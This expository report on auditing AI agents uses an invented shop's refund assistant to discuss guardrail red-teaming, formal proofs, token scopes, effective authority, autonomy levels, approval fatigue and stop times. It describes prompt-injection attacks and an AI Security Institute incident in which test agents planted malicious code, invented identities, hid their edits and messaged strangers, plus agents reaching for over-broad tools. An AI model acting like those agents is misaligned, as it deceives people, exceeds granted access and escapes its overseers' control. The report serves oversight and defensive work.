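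Who does the testing seems to matter at least as much as how long it takes. Nobody in the prize programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-classifier version, but expert testers outside it did, using automated tools and substantial effort. Anthropic's staff produced all these figures, although British and American government institutes also red-teamed some versions of the system.

### What a proof adds

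For a fixed rule written in code, a mathematical proof can cover every input, including the ones an attacker would choose. Such proofs used to take a great deal of labor. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system core, took about twenty person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a joint project with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

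Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) explain the method in *Pre-QED*. Many open-source projects maintain fuzz tests, small programs that feed random bytes to a library to see whether it crashes. Software compiles the library and its fuzz test into one program and generates a theorem that the program ends normally, without memory errors or failed checks, on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. Claude then writes a proof in the Rocq language, typically about 600,000 lines long. Nobody has to read it, because a small program, the Rocq kernel, checks every step. When Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library and proves the theorem for the patched version. The project covered 239 fuzz tests and uncovered hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes and which random testing would probably miss.

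The shop's payment code is far smaller than most of these libraries. A similar proof could plausibly establish that, whatever the model outputs, the code never sends a refund that takes the total refunds for an order above 200 euros unless the approval system holds an approval. Testing can't guarantee this. The email filter can't be proved correct in this way because nobody has a formal definition of an attack email.

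Anyone relying on a proof must still trust the theorem, the mathematical model of the processor and operating system, and the program that checks the proof. Ordinary testing can check some of this. *Keel* (2026) describes a proof checker, itself proved sound, for small programs that run inside the Linux kernel. Its developers still tested it on about 64 million deliberately altered inputs to find out whether the compiled code behaves on a real machine as the proof assumes. The checker never crashed, and the same tests found several bugs in a comparable checker.

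The theorem is the harder part to get right. Lim and colleagues constructed an example of a library that returns data in pieces. Its fuzz test reads only once, and a proof can establish that a single read never goes wrong. But the library compares each request with the total length of the data instead of with what is left. If a program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte source, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end. The proof is valid but misses this bug because it covers only the first read.

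They propose to prove theorems about every legal sequence of calls instead. Because such theorems are harder to prove, they have published test programs for 29 libraries as a challenge. They have some interest in the contrast because they developed the alternative, but the example is easy to check by hand. A refund check can have the same gap. A proof that no single unapproved refund exceeds 200 euros does not rule out three unapproved refunds of 180 euros on one order.

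Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing in *The proof is in the spec* for a company that does formal verification, describe two ways a checked proof can mislead. One is that the proof may be about a mathematical copy of the program that doesn't match the program. They cite a benchmark in which leading AI models wrote formal descriptions of real systems. The descriptions were almost always grammatical but scored only about 46% on agreement with the code. Anthropic and Theorem largely avoid this problem by proving theorems about the compiled program.

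The other is that the theorem may not express the intended claim. In one of their examples, an AI tool had to translate a deliberately false claim: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The tool declared *x* to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. A theorem about the refund limit could contain a less obvious error, such as assuming that every amount is in euros when some customers paid in pounds.

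Even a theorem that captures the rule perfectly doesn't show that 200 euros is a sensible limit, since a fraudster who files fifty false claims of 190 euros each would still get paid. An auditor who receives a proof should therefore read the theorem and its assumptions closely, let the checker verify the proof, and ask the shop how it chose the rule.

### What a test report has to state

For the shop's email filter, a usable report could be as short as this invented one:

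> The shop tested version 12 of the email filter, with a threshold of 0.7, in front of the refund assistant as configured on 1 December 2026. It ran 3,000 harmless emails, picked at random from November's mail, through the filter, which wrongly blocked 24 (0.8%). Five outside testers then spent 120 hours writing attacks. They could see whether the filter blocked an email, but not the email's score or the filter's code. Of the 2,600 emails they sent, seven got through, the first after 31 hours, and one of these led the assistant to pay a refund that the shop did not owe. This result expires on 1 March 2027, or as soon as anyone changes the filter, the model, the instructions or the tools.

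Reporting the version and threshold keeps readers from crediting one system with another's results, which can easily happen with the 2025 classifiers. The description of the test set shows whether the harmless emails came from real customers or from a supplier's collection. The description should also explain how the testers decided what counted as a failure. In Anthropic's studies, a language model graded the answers against a list of expected details, and the number of "serious" failures depends on the cutoff the researchers chose.

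The report should state the testers' access and effort together. "Nobody got through" is stronger evidence after 1,700 hours with money at stake than after an afternoon of guessing, and the experts who beat the two-classifier version also had automated tools. The report should also count failures and describe their consequences, including faults in the software around the guardrail. Seven missed emails out of 2,600 doesn't predict the shop's failure rate in ordinary use, because the testers chose those emails. The public version can leave out how the attacks worked.

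Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings list the assumptions they depend on and expire automatically when any of them stops holding. They suggest periodic in-depth reviews, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. For the shop, a nightly script could compare the live configuration with the one in the report and mark the result as expired if the two differ.

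## Access privileges: what an AI system can reach

A proof that the refund code never exceeds its limit protects the shop only if every payment goes through that code. An auditor has to know what the assistant can reach to tell whether it can make payments another way. An access privilege is a system's right to read, change or trigger something through an account, token or tool.

A capability is something the model is able to do, such as writing a database command that deletes every order, even if the assistant's login would block it. A permission is something the assistant's instructions allow. If they say to search the mailbox only about refunds, the assistant has permission for only those searches, even though its token gives access to the whole mailbox. Security engineers often use "permission" for privileges too. Effective authority is everything the system can cause by combining its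 privileges, including results nobody meant to allow.

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2024) uses a similar concept, "available affordances", meaning the resources and opportunities a system has for influencing the world. A system's absolute capabilities are what it could do with any imaginable affordances, and its contextual capabilities are what it can do with those it has now. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do after using its present affordances to get more. For instance, a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers may be able to browse the web and find a calculator.

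Effective authority resembles reachable capability but leaves out the model's skill. That omission suits an auditor, because the developer may soon replace the model with one that is better at finding routes through the same accounts. Affordances are also broader than privileges. They include the number of people the system deals with and opportunities that nobody granted, such as a stranger who believes a false story. The framework recommends auditing any proposal to change a system's affordances, which for the shop would include a mailbox token with wider access.

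### One tool call, step by step

An account is an identity that a service recognises. A token is a string of characters that a program presents instead of a password. Its scopes are the named groups of operations it covers, such as "read mail". OAuth is a standard for giving a program a token without giving it the password. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format that agents use to find and call outside tools. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), describes OAuth as the primary way of authorising agents' access in MCP.

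Suppose the shop's mailbox search runs on an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents. The search for earlier complaints about the cracked kettle then works like this:

1. When the shop installs the assistant, an employee follows a link to the email provider's sign-in page, which lists the scopes that the tool requests.
2. She signs in and agrees. The provider returns a one-time code, which the MCP server exchanges for an access token.
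3. Weeks later, the kettle email arrives. The loop software asks the MCP server for its tools and passes their names, descriptions and argument formats to the model.
4. The model's tool call, a search for the order number, goes through the loop software to the MCP server.
5. The MCP server turns it into a request to the email provider and attaches the token.
6. The provider checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and covers searches, and returns the matching emails by the same route.

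The employee made her decision in the second step, and the provider's check in the sixth step uses no information about the kettle. The provider would return the same emails if a planted instruction had caused the search, or if a thief had copied the token. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity, warns that a bearer token works for anyone who presents it and that a static API key gives broad access to a service, with no scopes to limit it. An extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties each token to a secret key that stays with the program, which makes many stolen tokens useless.

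*MAP* (Ma, Dai et al., 2026) studies MCP servers that connect agents to databases. Such a server typically logs in with a username and password from its configuration, and the database checks every later command against that login's permissions. If a reporting tool and a maintenance tool share one login, the database gives both the same rights.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the rights the job needs. This limits the damage from an accident or error, and it leaves auditors fewer programs to check when somebody misuses a right. For the refund assistant, least privilege would mean a login that can only read the orders table and a payment key that can only refund past buyers.

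A service may not offer such narrow permissions, or scopes. An email provider, for example, is unlikely to have a scope that covers only messages about refunds. *OAuthHub* (2026), which examined apps from Google's marketplace, suggests that Google's scopes are so coarse that apps have to fetch raw data and discard what they don't need.

There may also be no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines this question using Google's published tables for 517 APIs, in which any one of several scopes may authorise the same operation and the developer chooses which to request. Suppose the shop could confirm a purchase with either a right to read all orders or a right to read all invoices. Neither right includes the other, so somebody has to decide which records are more sensitive.

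Nobody knows in advance exactly what access an agent will need. MCP recommends starting with minimal scopes and requesting more when necessary, but an agent working overnight may have nobody to ask. Letting a model choose is also risky. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes earlier tests in which leading models withheld access that a task needed while granting access it didn't need.

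Excess rights matter most when someone else can direct the program that holds them. Norm Hardy described the classic case in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler had the right to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file for its debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to detect that it was using its own right to carry out the user's request.

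An agent is especially prone to this because the model receives its operator's instructions and a stranger's email as one text. The compiler accepted only a file name from its users, but the assistant accepts whole paragraphs, and the model may treat any of them as an instruction. Ma and colleagues demonstrated this with a server that was meant only to read data but whose login had administrative rights. Planted text led the agent to choose an administrative command that deleted a table of users' names and email addresses, and the audit log recorded the deletion as a valid operation by an authorised account.

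The proposed remedy, MAP, runs on the computer that hosts both the server and the database. It assigns each server process a maximum privilege of read, write or administer, and blocks any command that requires a higher one. On 123 working servers, it preserved normal behaviour. It added 28 microseconds to the average query and cut median throughput by 13.6%. MAP does not control which tables a process may read, so a confused deputy limited to reading can still disclose every customer's address.

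Hardy proposed that whoever names a resource should also supply the right to access it. In the shop, the loop software could confirm the customer's identity and give the order tool a token that opens only that customer's orders. The tool would then be unable to open other people's orders, whatever the customer wrote.

### Computing effective authority

To work out effective authority, an auditor draws a graph in which each node is a right and each arrow leads from rights already held to a right they make available. Some steps need two rights at once. Let *R*₀ be the set of rights the shop granted, and let a rule *S* → *r* mean that holding every right in *S* is enough to obtain *r*. Then

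*R*ₖ₊₁ = *R*ₖ ∪ {*r* : there is a rule *S* → *r* with *S* ⊆ *R*ₖ}

With a finite list of rights, the set eventually stops growing, and what it then contains is the effective authority.

Suppose the shop's mailbox is also the recovery address for its administration panel, the website where staff manage accounts. Anyone can click "forgot password" there, which sends a reset code to the mailbox. An outsider could do this, then email the assistant and try to get it to quote the code in a reply.

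| Round | Right | How the assistant gets it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Read the mailbox, reply to customers, look up orders, pay refunds within the limit | The shop granted it |
| 1 | Open the administration panel, through the outsider | The mailbox receives the code, and a reply can pass it on |
| 2 | Create a staff account on the refunds team | The panel allows it |
| 3 | Pay a refund of any amount | The false employee approves it by name |

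Nobody listed the administration panel among the assistant's privileges, and the 200-euro check works correctly throughout. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, points out that an attacker who manipulates an agent gains the combined capabilities of its tools. In this example, the attacker can use those capabilities to reach the administration panel as well. The shop can prevent this by moving the recovery address to another mailbox, or by requiring a second proof of identity that never passes through the assistant's mailbox.

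The graph shows what could happen, so it may raise false alarms about routes no one would ever take. A missing arrow is worse than a false alarm, and arrows are easy to miss because they depend on how other companies' services work.

The calculation also assumes a fixed list of rights, but real systems create new accounts and tokens. Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman studied the general case in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). Their model is a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing to protect. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over that thing. Commands check for certain rights and, if they are present, add or remove rights, or create or delete rows and columns. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that lacked it.

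They proved this question undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly for every such system. The proof makes the table imitate an arbitrary computer program. Cells store the program's memory, commands carry out its steps, and new rows and columns add memory as needed. The right leaks exactly when the program finishes, and Alan Turing had already shown that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will finish.

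The result does not prevent an auditor from settling the question for a particular shop, and a general method can answer it for some restricted models. If commands cannot create anything, the table has finitely many states and a computer can in principle search them all, though this may take far too long. The question is also decidable if each command makes only one change. Anita Jones, Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder analysed the take-grant model in 1976. In that model, programs can create others but can pass rights on only in a few fixed ways, and finding the answer takes time proportional to the size of the graph that represents the rights.

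The shop's graph is easy to analyze because its rules only add rights from a fixed list. An agent that can open accounts or start other agents needs a further restriction, such as a rule that a new token never has more rights than the token used to create it. The auditor can then treat each new token as a copy of its parent.

### How much excess privilege exists

In the broadest recent count for databases, Ma and colleagues compared the rights specified in the setup instructions of 254 public MCP servers with the operations in each server's code. For 207 servers (81.5%), the instructions specify more rights than the code appears to use. Forty-seven servers' instructions specify complete administrative control, though 31 of these servers only read or insert records. The researchers also found working passwords or other login details in the published files of 46 servers.

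These figures describe the access that developers recommend, and careful organizations can grant less. The comparison also leaves out queries that users configure only at run time, so some servers may need more access than their code shows, and the 81.5% figure could be too high. Even so, reading three tables hardly justifies one server's request for database superuser rights.

*SkillScope* (2026) reports a much lower share for agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent loads for a type of task. It confirmed excess privilege in 6,590 of 68,312 skills, or 9.6%. It examined actions beyond what the task requires, while Ma and colleagues examined rights that a server might never use, so the two percentages measure different things. Nearly 45% of the affected skills collected too much data.

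An earlier survey, *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), found that 1,438 of 2,562 MCP applications contain network functions and 1,237 contain functions that use system resources. Many of these applications need that access. To check a particular server, an auditor could use the toolkit from *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026), which searches Python code for risky functions and monitors the server in an isolated environment.

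Ordinary cloud software also holds more access rights than it needs. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) found that applications with one policy for all their functions held about 96 times the rights they needed, while those with a separate policy for each function held 3.6 times. Even a tight policy can become too broad when the cloud provider later splits a right into smaller ones. According to *MCP-38*, MCP systems gain permission scopes when features are added and keep them after those features are removed.

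Agents can also choose among the access rights they hold, and they often use broader ones than a task needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks, each with three narrow tools and three broader ones. Any of the six tools could complete the task, but the narrow ones sometimes returned temporary errors. Six models used a broader tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of tasks, and the worst did so in 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. GPT-5.2 used a broader tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

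Labs have since released newer models, and Yang and colleagues found that additional training greatly reduced agents' tendency to pick broad tools. A simpler option is for the deployer not to connect those tools.

### Nineteen actions on the open internet

A single broad permission can let an AI system do a great deal. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes what some agents did with internet access during a test of their hacking skills. The institute was comparing two simulated networks in which agents had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. It ran seven models 122 times in total. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and turned off the developers' misuse classifiers to measure the models' full ability.

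On 28 July 2026, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert and then reviewed all 122. In ten runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which the institute used in 43 runs, took 17 of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

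Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort. It tried to put malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to press a maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent real people messages and files intended to make them, or their AI coding tools, run malicious code. Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm, although it says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

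Nobody had told the agents to deceive people. They were trying to finish the task, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it seem impossible to solve within its intended scope. The faulty prompt explains only part of the behaviour, because some agents did the same with correct instructions. The institute had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it assumed that models with alignment training did not need that instruction.

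The agents used internet access that the institute had granted them for downloads. The same connection also let them create accounts and write to strangers, because no technical limit restricted it to downloads. No agent broke out of the isolated environment that separated it from the institute's other systems. The institute is now adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a run, and will require a justification for each grant of internet access.

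Agents did this in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, but that rate is a poor guide to how often they would do it in ordinary use. The test conditions were unusual, agents reused one another's accounts, and the institute cannot yet tell when the main agent understood that its actions were real. The incident does show that agents can behave this way without an attacker. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that compromise the operator's controls, without direction from the operator or an adversary. A confused deputy falls outside this definition because it acts on an adversary's direction, but tighter privileges limit the damage in both cases.

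### What a privilege statement should contain

NIST has been working on agents' identities and access rights since February 2026, when Booth and colleagues published their concept paper. They ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions are hard to predict, how to handle authority an agent exercises for someone else, and whether a user may see an answer an agent has assembled from several sources. The project focuses on agents inside organisations and leaves outside agents from untrusted sources for later. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to the programme for a talk by Galluzzo (2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*).

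NIST's August post, which draws on those comments, recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. If an agent uses an employee's login, nobody can tell from the log which actions were the agent's and which were the employee's. The post also favours short-lived tokens with narrow permissions. With an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, a program can request permission for something as specific as a single 64-euro refund on one order. Another specification, Transaction Tokens, is meant to narrow access rights as one agent passes work to the next. The post warns against relying on people to approve every access request, because they get used to clicking "allow".

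NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting tokens in September, and a post by Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, followed in October. The concept paper promises a practice guide with worked examples. For now, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's page, offers a summary of the comments and invites more. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the term US agencies now use for AI.)

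Until such a guide exists, a shop can describe each credential with seven fields:

| Field | Mailbox token | Payment key |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | The refunds folder of the shop's mailbox | The shop's account at the payment service |
| Operation | Search and read | Return money from an earlier purchase to its buyer |
| Limit | Messages from the past 12 months | 5,000 euros a day in total |
| On whose behalf | The refunds team, through the assistant's own account | The shop, through the assistant's own account |
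| Duration | One hour, renewable until 1 March 2027 | One day, with a new key each morning |
| Ability to delegate | None | None |
| Revocation | The head of IT, effective within an hour | The head of finance, effective at once |

A consent screen like the one the employee clicked through usually covers little more than the first two fields. The limit can matter a great deal. A daily cap of 5,000 euros would have stopped the fraudster after twenty-six of the fifty false claims, each for 190 euros.

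The entries have to describe what the credential allows, even if the assistant's software uses less. If the email provider offers no scope for a single folder, the first entry must read "the whole mailbox", and the shop should list as a guardrail the code that limits searches to that folder. An auditor can check the entry by taking the token from a test copy of the assistant and using it directly to request a message from another folder. She can test revocation by cancelling the token and repeating a permitted search until it fails. Some services check only a token's signature and expiry time, so they accept a cancelled token until it expires.

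## Autonomous functions: what an AI system does without being asked

Two shops could give their refund assistants the same mailbox token and payment key. In the first shop, the assistant handles an email only after an employee reads it and clicks "handle this". In the second, every new email starts the assistant, at any hour. The two shops' lists of credentials would be identical, but a fraudster with fifty false claims would have to get each one past an employee in the first shop, while the second shop's assistant could process them all overnight before any employee saw them.

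An autonomous function is something a system starts, continues or completes without a person's decision at that point. For example, two assistants may both be able to complete a 64-euro refund without approval, while only one can start work without being asked. An auditor can establish which functions are autonomous by observing the system. She needs to find out what starts a run, how long it can last, which steps wait for approval, whether the system can create other agents or change its own settings, and who can stop it and how fast.

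Agents that start without a request are already common. Staufer and colleagues list six business platforms, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and n8n, whose agents can start when an email arrives or a database changes and then work with no person involved. In November 2026, OpenAI described a system of its own in which alerts and software changes trigger coding agents to find and fix whatever is slowing ChatGPT down.

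Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement. They treat it as a choice that developers can make separately from the agent's skill and its tools. For example, a highly capable agent with dozens of tools can be designed to ask before every step. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) similarly separates autonomy from permission. An agent may take part in making payments but still have to wait for approval each time. At a higher level of autonomy, it can act alone within set bounds, and at a still higher level, it can pass some of its authority to other agents.

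### Five levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues name their five levels after the role that remains for the user. The refund assistant could work at any of them:

| Level | User's role | How the refund assistant would work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | An employee handles the claim and asks the assistant to look up an order or draft a reply |
| 2 | Collaborator | The employee and the assistant divide the work, and she can take over any part of it |
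| 3 | Consultant | The assistant plans and does the work but asks for her opinion, for example on whether a crack looks like shipping damage |
| 4 | Approver | The assistant contacts her only when it is stuck, lacks a password or needs a signature for a consequential step |
| 5 | Observer | The assistant does everything, and she can read the log or switch it off |

An autonomy level number means little unless the supplier names the scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several recent scales, which conflict. In one, level 2 is "AI as a consultant", which contributes only when a person calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant and the agent takes the lead, so a supplier advertising a "consultant-level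 agent" could mean either arrangement.

One product can also span several levels. Staufer and colleagues place ChatGPT Agent at levels 2 to 4, and HubSpot's Breeze agents at levels 1 to 3 while a customer is setting them up and at level 5 once they are running. Breeze requires approval by default, but agents that start automatically can work without it. The refund assistant is at level 4 when it holds a 640-euro refund for an espresso machine and close to level 5 when it refunds the kettle. An auditor therefore has to describe each function separately, and an overall level for the product adds little.

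The word "user" causes another difficulty, because Feng and colleagues define it as whoever makes the initial request. In the shop, the user is therefore the customer, who has no say over approvals, and not the employee who approves refunds. Their definition also allows the user to be another AI system, so a level 4 agent may have no human approver. A useful statement has to specify who approves and whether that is a person.

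If an employee confirms every refund without looking, the assistant is still classified as level 4, but it pays out the same money as a level 5 assistant, only later. Feng and colleagues list this kind of rubber-stamping as an open problem. They also point out that a level 4 agent that needs only one simple approval to earn money carries about the same risk as a level 5 agent that earns money alone.

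They propose that outside bodies issue "autonomy certificates", which would state the maximum autonomy level of an agent with a particular model, prompts, tools and environment. A change to any of these could invalidate the certificate. To find the level, a tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, the agent is at level 5. If not, the tester adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent reaches the threshold.

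This procedure seems to measure the wrong thing. It finds how much help an agent needs to succeed, which depends heavily on the skill that the framework sets out to separate from autonomy. A refund assistant that often pays the wrong customer might need an employee's advice to pass the test, so the tester would put it at level 3 even if the shop runs it unattended every night. An auditor learns more by checking which steps actually wait for a person.

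### How long agents run and how often people step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, up to early 2026. It measures the length of a "turn", which lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It rose smoothly across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause, and then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. Turn length is a rough measure of autonomy, since a faster model finishes the same unsupervised work sooner.

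New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, though experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%), so the interruption rate doesn't measure how often people stop something dangerous.

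The study also examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. About 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, ranging from 67% for the most complex tasks to 87% for the simplest, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these judgements from one tool call at a time and sometimes detected a person where there was none, so Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. However, the figures leave out any later review by customers, which Anthropic cannot observe.

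Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where people can undo most changes. The refund assistant routinely emails customers, which is Anthropic's example of an irreversible action, so the average is not very reassuring for a shop.

### Whether approval catches errors

Claude Code originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic review by a classifier the default on most of its subscription plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* justifies the change partly by reporting that users approve 97% of permission prompts.

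A 97% approval rate proves little by itself, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 3% deserved a refusal. Measuring whether people catch errors requires showing them commands already known to be dangerous. Anthropic ran such a test, and the website Hyrax reports that people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier caught 937 (89%). People blocked roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but bias would have to be very large to account for the whole gap. A buyer would also want to know the classifier's false-alarm rate.

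*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which an agent sometimes exceeded its authority. Participants who reviewed actions as they came up approved 96 of 238 overreaching ones (40%). Permission rules that other participants wrote in advance blocked a smaller share. In an initial sample of 94 people, only 16 of whom wrote rules, the difference was 25 percentage points. This is some evidence in favour of asking people to review actions as they come up, although a reviewer who approves 40% of overreaching actions is a weak final safeguard.

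Users sometimes approve harmful actions partly because the approval screen tells them too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of coding agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), which tested four approval screens on 80 people, notes that the conventional one omits the action's details, the relevant policy, the earlier steps and their combined effect. An employee reviewing a 180-euro refund on such a screen cannot see that the same order has already received two other refunds.

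Refusing an agent's requests may not be enough to keep it within bounds either. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, and the agent then continued with another approach. The practitioner could not tell whether it still respected the boundary.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of single prompts. Hyrax infers that people read plans carefully, though some may just prefer a different way of writing the code. Even so, a few well-informed decisions probably protect the shop better than many hurried ones. If the shop required approval for refunds above 50 euros instead of 200, the same employees would have far more refunds to review and might examine the large ones less closely.

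### A stop time of 35 seconds

In November 2026, OpenAI claimed in *Control Room* that a central system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. This is more exact than "we can switch it off at any time", which is hard to test because it doesn't specify what stops or when. OpenAI's claim covers research jobs, such as training and evaluation, but not ChatGPT or any other product.

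凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Control Room stops a job. A job has to request each new piece of model output, and once Control Room has marked it as stopped, the software that runs the model rejects the next request. A cache, which temporarily stores earlier authorisations, delays the stop, and OpenAI is working to shorten the delay. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software rejects all requests that depend on it until service returns.

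The claim defines when timing starts and stops and the longest time allowed. An auditor with access could order halts at random moments and time the last output of each job. One job that kept producing output for 40 seconds after the order would refute the claim. She could also shut down Control Room in a test and check that output stops.

The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act. When agents at the UK AI Security Institute misused their internet access in July, the staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. In the shop, an alert at two in the morning may go unanswered until eight. Stopping a model's output also doesn't recall a payment that the payment service has already accepted.

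Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop only 20 of 30 agents, and some business platforms can only stop all their agents at once. A shop that has to shut down its stock and delivery agents to stop a few bad refunds will probably hesitate.

### The fields of an autonomy statement

An autonomy statement has to limit the number of runs as well as the length of each one. Suppose a customer's out-of-office message answers every email. The assistant's reply triggers that message, which starts another run, and the exchange can go on all night without any run exceeding its length limit.

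For the refund assistant, the statement might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the refund assistant | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Every new email in the refunds folder, at any hour | Send an email at night and find the run in the log |
| Length and number of runs | At most 10 steps per email and five runs per order per day | Set up an automatic reply and count the runs |
| Steps without a person | Replies to customers; transfers that keep an order's total at or below 200 euros | Compare all payments with all approvals |
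| Steps that wait for a person | Any transfer that takes the total above 200 euros; an employee on the refunds team decides, with the email, the order and earlier refunds on screen | Request 200.01 euros and look at the screen |
| Approval in practice | In November 2026, employees refused 9 of 140 real requests and 16 of 20 false ones that the shop had planted | Plant new false requests |
| Other agents | The assistant cannot create or start any | Inspect its tools and credentials |
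| Own settings | The assistant cannot change its instructions, limits, filters or tools | Attempt each change with its credentials |
| Stop | Anyone on the refunds team can stop it from a phone; the last tool call goes out within 60 seconds, and payments already submitted go through | Stop it at random moments and time the last call |

The firm that built the assistant could fill in most of these entries, but the figures for approval in practice depend on the shop's employees. Those figures also need a larger test, because with 16 of 20 planted requests refused, the true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%.

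## Disclosure: what developers publish and what a full record would contain

Once a shop has written down its assistant's guardrails, credentials and autonomous functions, it has to decide who may read that record. Companies already publish several kinds of document about AI systems, but most serve other purposes, such as reporting model test results or helping one program find another.

### What existing formats cover

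A system card is a developer's report on the risks, safeguards and test results of a model or product. According to Staufer and colleagues, OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Agent covers topics including jailbreaks, hallucinations, fairness, hacking skills and autonomy. Developers write these cards before any customer sets up the product, so a card cannot list the shop's mailbox token. *Policy Cards* (2025) argues that these documents describe how a developer trained and tested a system but set no binding rules for its use, and proposes a machine-readable set of operating rules for each deployment.

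An MCP tool comes with a name, a description and an argument format. Since 2025, the server's developer can also add optional hints, for example that the tool only reads data, but the protocol's specification warns against relying on hints from an untrusted server. Even an accurate description leaves out the access rights of the login that the tool uses. A developer can also change a tool after a customer has vetted it.

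Agent2Agent, a protocol Google released in April 2025, lets agents from different companies find each other and pass on tasks. A company publishes a card for its agent at a fixed address on its website. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) reports that the card has 14 fields, 8 of them required. The fields include the agent's name, skills, web address and sign-in method, but none is for guardrails, access privileges or autonomous functions. Task requests also lack this information. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that the receiving agent can check who is asking but not whether the asker has the authority to make that request. If a customer's personal agent accepted store credit instead of her 64 euros, the shop could not tell whether she had allowed it to.

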